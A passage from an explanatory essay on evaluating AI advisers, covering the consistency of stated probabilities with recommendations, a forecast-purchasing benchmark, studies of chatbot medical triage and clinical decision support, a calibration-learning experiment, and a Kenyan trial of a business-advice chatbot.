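Rewarding only the warnings produced the best warnings in separate conversations but hardly improved the probabilities. Because the warnings were now much better than the probabilities, the model contradicted itself more often, to the user's benefit. Rewarding only the probabilities made them far more accurate but barely improved warnings in a separate conversation. Rewarding both on different examples worked well either way.

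The fourth version tries most directly to make recommendations follow from probabilities, but on hail it lowered agreement between them in both formats. In the same conversation, the new contradictions did little harm and were probably close calls. A model that states 0.31 can easily slip when the threshold is 0.3, whereas one that always states 0.95 and always warns never contradicts itself at thresholds up to 0.9. In separate conversations, the contradictions did enough harm to cancel nearly all the gain from better probabilities. The same training worked as intended on a set of clinical notes, where agreement in the same conversation rose by 9 points and regret fell by 0.114. With Llama-3.1-8B, it made the hail warnings slightly worse.

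Agreement between the recommendation and the stated probability is therefore a poor target on its own. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) makes the general point that a model can act in line with its stated probabilities or against them, whether or not they are well calibrated.

### What a model's "belief" could be

These tests treat the stated probability as the model's belief, or at least as a stand-in for it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption without needing to know the losses the model assigns to different errors. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's illness, someone who knows that probability should not be able to predict the illness better by also seeing the model's decision. In four diagnosis tasks, the decisions did improve prediction, so the models had used information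 that their stated probabilities left out. The improvement was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number per case could explain a model's answers to many questions. They asked each model 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions, on each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for capable models and much less well for weak ones. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers.

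Another candidate is the frequency of an answer over repeated samples, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. But a model that puts the chance of hail at 60% and always names the more likely outcome will answer "hail" 100% of the time. Asking for a probability several times avoids this problem and shows how much the figure varies. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about a case five times, then sampled several probabilities from each beginning. Typically, about half of the variation within a case came from differences between the beginnings. A user who asks once sees the result of only one line of reasoning and might have received a different figure in another conversation.

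The third candidate is the probability that a model's choices imply. If the model warns at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but not at 0.4 or above, it acts as though the chance of hail were between 0.3 and 0.4. This inference requires a single switching point. In the data-table task, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always had one, while Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had one in only 45% to 71% of cases, depending on the number of features. The switching point can also depend on wording. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the act was described as a bet than when the prompt stated equivalent costs. Risk aversion could explain this difference as well as confusion could, and the difference was small for the strongest model.

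An evaluator can infer a model's probability from its choices only by knowing which losses the model is using. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, inferring the losses from stated probabilities and diagnoses. When GPT-5 with high reasoning described its own losses, the description fitted only 58% of its decisions, while the inferred losses fitted 75%. When the researchers told it which losses to use, its implied losses moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. Putting its own earlier probability into the prompt raised the fit to 100%, but also changed its implied losses, making it less inclined to put off a diagnosis.

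This may help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept or refuse contracts were approximately rational, given the chances of success they stated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models expressed uncertainty but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. The contract test checked whether some threshold fitted the model's choices, and a model could have such a threshold but fail to adjust it when the penalty changes.

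### From buying a forecast to committing to an act

The hail test supplies the evidence in the prompt. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tests a longer process, in which the model also decides what information to buy. Each of the 1,251 cases uses a real day's demand for electricity in the United States or for hire bicycles in London. The model sees two weeks of past demand and can buy forecasts from specialised forecasting programs. It then commits to a capacity for each three-hour block of a day one or seven days ahead. Unused capacity carries a smaller penalty than unmet demand. The combined score, where lower is better, gives equal weight to the share of the forecasting budget spent and to the loss in excess of the minimum possible with perfect knowledge of demand.

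| Decision maker | Loss | Credits spent on forecasts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.304 | 2,802 | 0.396 |
| Fixed rule using past demand at each hour | 0.317 | 0 | 0.515 |
| Fixed rule buying the Chronos-2 forecast | 0.305 | 108,783 | 0.865 |
| Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning | 0.365 | 1,209 | 1.047 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.516 | 2,886 | 2.641 |
| Perfect knowledge of demand | 0.268 | none | 0 |

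OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the rule that always bought the expensive forecast, while spending about a fortieth as much. Not counting what it spent, it saved about a quarter as much over the free rule as perfect knowledge would have. None of the eight configurations of smaller, locally run models beat the free rule, and some did worse when they could buy forecasts than when they couldn't. In one case, Gemma 4 12B spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day in question.

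Astra's spending on forecasts depended on its instructions. In 16 cases, telling it to count their price cut its spending by 98.5% and raised its loss by only 1.6%. Astra still outperformed the other decision makers when Nagashima weighted loss and spending differently. In a smaller repeat of 100 cases, it again came first, but its advantage over the best fixed rule could have been luck. The contracts are also simulated, and the cases cover only 16 dates.

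The benchmark scores what a model bought and the capacities it chose, but doesn't require the model to report a demand forecast. A poor plan could come from misjudging demand or from choosing the wrong capacity for the demand expected, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. For an adviser that recommends acts, an evaluator should therefore score the probability with a proper score and the act with the user's losses. The probability matters even when the act is right, because the next user may have a different threshold. The act needs its own score because better probabilities may hardly improve the warnings, as happened with Qwen3-8B. The test should also match how people will use the adviser. If an app shows only a recommendation, its developer learns little from testing recommendations that the model made after stating a probability.

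## Medical advice: correct answers and what patients gained

An adviser can give the right probability and recommendation and still not help the user, who has to describe the problem, understand the reply and act on it. The simulated farmers and telegraph companies of earlier sections did all three perfectly. Patients often don't, and medical researchers have measured how much this reduces the benefit of a good answer.

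### Where the correct answers went

The clearest measurement comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and revised each one until they agreed which of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

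The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

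| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which would raise a rate of 33% to about 46%. The groups did not clearly differ in their choice of action. These chatbots had plenty of medical knowledge, but their value, in Murphy's sense, was about zero for choosing an action and negative for naming a condition.

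The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, or 69% on average. The rate of identifying relevant conditions had therefore fallen by about 26 percentage points by the time the model replied, and it fell by at least 34 more between the reply and the user's final answer.

Much of the first loss came from what users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message lacked necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

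The second loss came when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at identifying the relevant ones.

The scoring may make the gap in naming conditions look larger than it was. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and wrong ones were not penalised, so listing more conditions could only help. Scores for choosing an action could not be raised this way, and there the models alone were only about 12 points ahead of their users. The choice of action also matters more to patients, who can go to hospital without knowing the diagnosis.

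Two tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% on conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on a given scenario hardly predicted real people's results.

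The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. Bean and colleagues also collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. The study leaves open whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between a model's own accuracy and what its users gain from it. A newer model could ask about symptoms that users leave out. It may be harder to reduce the loss that occurs after the model replies, because that depends on how the user interprets the reply.

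### The price of a missed emergency

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Scoring triage by the percentage of correct answers, as in the table above, treats a needless trip to hospital and a missed emergency as equally bad. Finley's percentages treated false alarms and missed tornadoes as equally bad too.

Under the cost-loss model, if a timely emergency visit prevents harm 50 times as bad as the cost of the visit, the patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 2%. If the chance is 3%, about 97 of every 100 such visits will be needless, but the advice to go will still have been right every time. Over-triage, or recommending more urgent care than a patient needed, is therefore not always a mistake. Under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than a patient needed, can also be reasonable if the chance of an emergency was small enough.

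OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases. Each came in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark meant to bias the answer. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters:

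- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Among cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. It also advised seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home. These errors in both directions might reflect confusion, but the same advice would also suit someone who pays little for a doctor's appointment and a great deal for an emergency visit.

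The 52% is 33 of 64 replies, which covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's replies to these were correct, though OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime.

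In a larger test, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases on a similar four-level scale. The models under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) overstated the urgency. They were right on only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

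The next table compares how often the chatbots in each test recommended immediate care for emergencies and for patients who could have waited a day or two.

| Test | Emergencies sent at once | 24-to-48-hour cases sent at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma and ketoacidosis | 48% | 22% |
| The same, with the textbook emergencies added | 83% | 22% |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 94% | 48% |

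Subtracting the second column from the first gives Peirce's measure, which is also the highest relative economic value any user could obtain. For ChatGPT Health it is about 0.27 without the textbook emergencies and 0.61 with them, so including those cases more than doubles the product's apparent value.

The share of emergencies in a test also matters. The psychiatric test had equal numbers of cases at each level of urgency, which is unlikely among people who consult a chatbot. Suppose that only one in ten of those who need care within two days is an emergency. Out of 1,000 such people, the chatbots would send about 94 emergencies and 428 others for immediate care, and would miss about six emergencies. Following their advice would then benefit only users with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.01 and 0.18.

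The 15 chatbots seem to differ mainly in how cautious they are. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that they ranked the cases similarly by urgency but used different cutoffs between urgency levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also rated more cases as more urgent than they were. Relabelling each chatbot's answers with its own rule, much as a weather forecast is recalibrated, raised accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies. But the researchers tested the rules only on reworded versions of the same cases, so the rules may not work as well on new patients.

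Over-triage often harms someone other than the patient. The non-profit Noora Health runs a service in India whose nurses answer families' questions about new mothers and babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes how developers first tuned an AI system for the service to catch as many emergencies as possible, because misses did more harm than false alarms. It caught real emergencies faster, but at the service's scale the number of false alarms became a problem. The simple cost-loss model gives every false alarm the same cost, but in a busy clinic false alarms do more harm as the queue grows, because each needless referral delays somebody else. The developers then built a new system, which has sorted 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies. They report an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies.

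### Did the exam format cause the failures?

The prompt in the ChatGPT Health test instructed the chatbot to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this format mattered. An earlier version suggested that a more natural conversation corrects the models' triage failures. The current version withdraws that as a general claim because the two experiments found effects in opposite directions.

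The first experiment used cases that the researchers had written with the help of language models. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The second experiment tested six models on the original 60 cases, without the added variations, presented in four formats. A doctor checked that the versions rewritten in a patient's words kept the same facts and urgency.

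| Wording | Answer | Within the accepted range, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The models now appeared to do worse in free text, but this was partly because of the scale. For the symptoms of ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the two language models that converted the answers into letters mostly chose C, so the advice counted as under-triage. All the free-text misses on the emergency cases were answers converted to C.

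By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Patients could not reply in either test in this dispute. For a patient with a glucose meter, conditional advice is better than any single-letter answer, because a cheap measurement changes the probability before she commits to an expensive visit. A patient who skips the measurement may be worse off than if the chatbot had just told her to go. Bean and colleagues' participants had trouble picking the right condition from a list of two or three, so it would be risky to assume that users will carry out every step of a plan.

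The dispute casts doubt on the 52% figure but doesn't refute it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. On the original prompt, the six models they tested under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. In the published data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the same four cases in their unvaried form. The researchers also acknowledge that the models gave a new answer in each format, so differences between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. Their results do show that testing in a single format cannot establish a model's overall emergency miss rate.

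### Doctors' agreement as ground truth

These written cases have no patient outcomes, and an answer counts as correct if it matches what doctors recommended. The ground truth is therefore agreement among doctors, which is weaker evidence than a rain gauge reading. How much weaker depends on the case.

In the ChatGPT Health test, three of the researchers, all physicians, assigned the letters independently with the relevant medical guidelines available. Their agreement was 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fifty clinicians rated the psychiatric cases without a list of guidelines. Each case received between five and eight ratings, and kappa was 0.50. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time, and less often on the middle levels than on the extremes.

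Disagreement among clinicians limits how well any adviser can score. If clinicians split three to one on every case, two chosen at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which is close to the actual rate. A chatbot that always gave the majority's answer would still disagree with a randomly chosen clinician on one case in four.

Researchers can get more agreement among doctors by selecting or rewriting cases, as Bean and colleagues' doctors did when they revised each scenario until they were unanimous. Scores on such cases are a weaker guide to performance with patients over whom doctors disagree. Researchers can also accept either of two neighbouring letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for half their cases, and ChatGPT Health was right on 99.5% of those where either C or D was accepted. This avoids penalising reasonable answers, but it hides any difference between a cautious adviser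 and a relaxed one.

Doctors can disagree about the asthma case, which produced most of the missed emergencies. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, but could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues classed this as an emergency under asthma guidelines, citing the poor breathing measurements in the fuller version of the case. The doctor who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think immediate emergency care was the only defensible choice. On 15 contested answers from across the test, this doctor's recommendation fell within the official range only six times.

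More data about asthma would not fully settle this kind of disagreement, because the recommendation "go to the emergency department now" combines a judgement of the patient's risk with a view of how many needless visits are acceptable to catch one emergency. A chatbot that estimates the risk exactly as the doctors do, but gives more weight to avoiding needless visits, will count as wrong. This may have happened with the psychiatric chatbots, which ordered cases similarly but drew different dividing lines, although poor calibration could produce the same pattern.

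In a better test, the adviser would estimate the probability of something observable, such as admission to hospital within two days, and researchers would score that estimate against real patients' records. Each health service could then choose its own threshold. Admission is also an imperfect measure, since it depends partly on what doctors decide. The confidence that chatbots state alongside a triage letter cannot replace this probability. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when its answer was right and 76% when its answer was wrong, and did not predict which answers were correct across different versions of the same case. The psychiatric chatbots stated high confidence 96% of the time, including in all 23 emergencies they missed.

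### Better notes and uncertain benefits in Kenya

In a trial with real patients, researchers can observe what happens to them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health owns in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read the notes as the officer types. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one. The officer can ignore it.

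The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff called them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, judged whether treatment had failed. Failures included return visits for the same symptoms, unplanned hospital visits, missed diagnoses and deaths.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, which were clearly better with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

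Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction can reverse because the share of patients seen by officers with the tool varied between clinics. It was 1,088 of 1,489 at one clinic and only 90 of 675 at another. If these officers saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment failed more often anyway, the raw percentages would hide a benefit.

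The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failures, but it did not rule out a benefit either. At the control group's rate of about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, the interval corresponds to a range from nine fewer failures to between one and two more. Using a separate statistical model, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it would almost certainly have missed a reduction of two or three failures per 1,000.

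Benefits of that size could still be worth having, because the model cost 4 US cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each would cost $8 to prevent, and if it prevented one, $40. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, which would more than cover the model's fee. Installing and maintaining the software costs extra, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that they have not counted everything.

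Some of the tool's value was lost because officers often did not fully follow its advice, even though they had medical training. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of the cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result from radiology, where doctors with an AI system's help read chest X-rays no better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the system alone.

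An earlier study of AI Consult seemed more encouraging, though its results for patients were much like those of the later trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to Penda clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The research team came from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

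Fewer errors may have made so little visible difference because most errors had little effect on how patients felt by the time the clinic called. The study's figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of the visits without AI Consult and a treatment error in about 55%, yet only 4% of patients were still unwell at the call. Some errors may matter later, such as missed high blood pressure. A count that treats all errors equally is therefore a poor measure of how many patients a tool has helped.

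When GPT-4.1 rather than doctors judged the same visits, the apparent reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. A language model may rate notes more favorably when another language model helped write them, so its ratings are doubtful as ground truth here.

Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing evidence than ratings, but they are rare in primary care. The whole randomised trial recorded 27 admissions and six deaths. In the comparison between the groups, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it were admitted to hospital or died, a difference that could be due to chance. Calculations made after the first results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Weather forecasters can collect that many cases in their ordinary work, but a clinical trial has to recruit and follow up every patient.

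### Learning from an adviser that doubts itself

An adviser can also change how well its users judge things on their own. In Korom and colleagues' study in Kenya, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among the clinicians who used it, which suggests they had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), released in November, reports an experiment that tested such learning directly. In it, 300 non-experts looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The correct answers came from three specialists who had classified every image unanimously. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's answer after each. Finally, they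 judged new cells without help. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus was 1 minus their Brier score in this last phase, so they could expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believed.

Everyone used the same AI system, which was right about 94% of the time, but each of three groups saw its output in a different form. The first group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious given that accuracy and had a reliability term of 0.036. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, with a reliability term of only 0.005. Most of these were below 10% or above 90%, as they should be for a system that is nearly always right. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast" for each cell.

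Only the first group became better calibrated. Its reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while those of the other two groups hardly changed. The participants had started out overconfident. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but nearly half of their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The well-calibrated display gave them another example of high confidence, which was justified by the AI system's accuracy but not by their own. The cautious display showed them a level of confidence closer to what their own accuracy justified.

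The first group became more cautious in general but did not learn which cells were hard. Its resolution rose slightly, from 0.058 to 0.068, but not clearly more than in the other two groups, and accuracy improved by about three points in all three. After the researchers corrected the answers for calibration errors, the final judgements were only slightly more informative in Blackwell's sense than the early ones, whichever display people had seen.

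That habit was still useful. Half of the cells were blasts, so answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25. By the figures above, the first group began slightly worse than that, at about 0.255, and ended at about 0.223, which is a skill of about 0.11 relative to always answering 50%. A doctor who trusted such a person's "95%" would have been badly misled at the start and less so at the end.

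The experiment took about an hour and covered one task, so it does not show whether the effect lasts or carries over to other judgements. The effect also depended on how cautious the learners were to begin with. People who were already too cautious would presumably have learned more from the confident display, or been made worse by the cautious one.

When users have the AI system at hand as they make a decision, calibrated probabilities are better to show because users can take them at face value. Softening them to teach the user would be a form of shading, like overstating the chance of rain. The researchers therefore recommend that developers keep the calibrated figure available and disclose when they have altered a display for teaching.

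## Business advice: the same adviser helps some firms and harms others

Questions such as "How can I get more customers?" have no agreed answer, whereas doctors can often agree on whether a patient needs an ambulance. Researchers can still measure the value of business advice without first deciding which advice was correct, by giving an adviser to some owners and not to others and comparing their firms' revenues and profits. Otis, Clarke and colleagues did this with 640 small business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024).

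### An adviser on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median participant was 26 years old, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Food, clothing and farming were the most common trades.

A randomly chosen group of 322 owners received an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. They could message it on WhatsApp as often as they liked. Its instructions were to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions for a Kenyan business with little money, and the owner could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo because earlier research had found that such guides have almost no effect. Both groups received regular reminders to use what they had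 been given.

About 36% of the participants already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the trial compares this adviser with whatever owners used before, which sometimes included AI.

The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which owners reported in four surveys over the next two months. The researchers announced in advance that they would check whether the effect varied with how well the firm had been doing, the owner's gender, and the owner's previous use of ChatGPT.

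### Who gained and who lost

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Monthly profit in the later surveys averaged 25,987 shillings with the adviser and 25,699 without it. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version of the study, reports opposite effects on firms that began below the median (called "weak" here) and firms that began above it ("strong"). The p-values in the table come from the online appendix by Otis and colleagues.

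| Firms | Estimated effect of the adviser | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | none detected | 0.32 |
| Weak | nearly 10% worse | under 0.01 |
| Strong | over 15% better | 0.07 |
| Strong compared with weak | over 0.20 standard deviations better | 0.01 |

The weak firms' loss is smaller than the strong firms' gain but better established, because strong firms' earnings varied more. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Its p-value rises only to 0.03 after a correction for testing three characteristics, and neither gender nor previous use of ChatGPT made a clear difference. The result can't be explained by the fact that weak firms tend to recover and strong ones to slip back, because that happens with or without an adviser.

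### Similar suggestions, different choices

Weak and strong owners used the adviser in much the same way. Among weak owners, 90% asked it something, and the median user sent nine messages. Among strong owners, 86% asked it something, and the median user sent eight. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict an owner's group from their questions. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the adviser's answers. A program trained on a few hundred owners could have missed subtler differences, but there was no obvious difference in what the two groups asked or were told.

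In the surveys, weak and strong owners described different recent changes to their businesses. Among weak owners, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and having the adviser raised this by about 12 percentage points. The adviser had no clear effect on how often strong owners mentioned these. Strong owners with the adviser were about 10 points more likely to mention the AI adviser itself, and they used about 20% more uncommon words, which Otis and colleagues take as a sign of changes tailored to the business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives the examples of an internet café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

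Otis and colleagues conclude that the adviser gave everyone both good and bad suggestions and that strong owners were better at choosing among them. Discounts reduce the income from each sale and advertisements cost money, so both lose money unless sales rise enough to cover them.

This explanation has weaker support than the effect on earnings, because the researchers did not randomise which suggestions owners carried out or measure the effect of any single one. One result in the appendix is also hard to reconcile with it. Without the adviser, strong owners mentioned discounts or advertising more often than weak ones did (55% against 41%), so the adviser raised weak owners to about the rate already normal among strong ones. Perhaps a discount makes money for a shop with plenty of passing customers and loses money for one without them. If so, the weak owners' circumstances mattered as well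 as their judgement, and the adviser was at fault for not distinguishing between the two kinds of shop. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether weak owners could learn to choose better or whether the harm reflects deeper differences in skill.

Two conversations in the appendix show how much can depend on the user. A milk seller from the weak group asked what else to stock and picked "other dairy products" from a list of five ideas. The seller could not find a reliable supplier, and customers disliked the new cheese and yoghurt. When the seller later told the adviser that yoghurt had failed and asked for more ideas, its first suggestion was to make cheese. The owner of a fast-food joint, from the strong group, was more sceptical. When the adviser recommended unusual dishes, the owner objected that these would cost more to make and that the customers had low or middle incomes.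 The adviser then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The second owner got more usable advice by arguing with the adviser, but two conversations are too few to show that the groups differed in this way.

### Why the cost-loss model does not fit

The cost-loss model, used to value Finley's tornado forecasts, assumes that the user is choosing between two known actions. A business owner who asks how to earn more has no list of actions until the adviser supplies one. The Kenyan adviser produced 4,207 different suggestions, and the most common, "community engagement", came up only 59 times. Relative economic value compares a forecast with a perfect one, but nobody knows the best possible suggestion for each firm, so advice can't be scored this way. An evaluator can only measure how much better or worse off owners are than they would have been without the adviser.

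That difference depends on which suggestions an owner carries out. Let *a* be the probability that she carries out a particular suggestion and *g* the resulting change in her profit. If the suggestions don't affect one another, then

value to the owner = *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + …,

with one term for each suggestion. Both *a* and *g* can differ between owners who receive identical advice. The value can also be negative. A user who knows how reliable a forecast is can ignore it when it is not worth following, but an owner who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones has no such protection. People who used the medical chatbots had similar trouble choosing among the conditions suggested to them.

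Suppose an adviser gives the same two suggestions to 100 shops that each make $100 a month in profit. Cutting prices would lower a shop's profit by $20, and stocking an item that customers keep asking for would raise it by $20. Each owner follows one suggestion.

| Owners | Cut prices | Stock the item | Average change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experienced | 10 | 40 | +$12 |
| 50 new | 40 | 10 | −$12 |
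| All 100 | 50 | 50 | $0 |

If the adviser raised profit by a fifth in half the shops and lowered it by a fifth in the other half, a trial that reported only the average would show no effect. Evaluators should report the effect on each group and choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who divides the sample in enough ways will find a difference by chance. They should also test directly whether the effect differs between groups, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another does not show that it does.

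Group averages also hide some losses. Ten of the experienced owners in the example lost $20 each, but researchers running a real trial could not identify them, because they never observe the same shop both with and without the adviser. They can compare the whole spread of earnings in each group. Otis and colleagues did this and found that the adviser had shifted the distribution down for weak firms and up for strong ones, so the result did not come from a few extreme cases.

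Results in percentages and in money can also lead to different conclusions. If a shop that earns $50 loses 10% and one that earns $200 gains 15%, their combined profit rises by $25, but the poorer owner is worse off. Whether to offer the adviser to both depends on how much weight the poorer owner's loss deserves, so an evaluator should report each owner's result as well as the total. The evaluator should also report how owners used the advice, because the remedy depends on it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East suggests giving the adviser more information about the firm and adding warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. Those changes might help weak owners, but they would need their own trial.

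### Trials of newer advisers

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and current models are far more capable. A newer adviser might ask the milk seller what customers wanted before suggesting anything, or warn a struggling shop against discounts. The Kenyan percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do, though owners would still have to choose which of its suggestions to follow.

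Several newer trials measure how businesses fare. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that gives half the entrepreneurs a customised language model to help them understand their customers and increase demand. Innovations for Poverty Action is helping to test a voice chatbot in a pilot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. J-PAL's *AI Saathi* outlines a smaller pilot in Pakistan, with 200 people in four groups, one of which will receive only business advice. With groups of 50, the pilot could easily miss effects as large as those in Kenya, where the standard deviation of monthly profit exceeded the average. The researchers intend the pilot to inform a larger trial.

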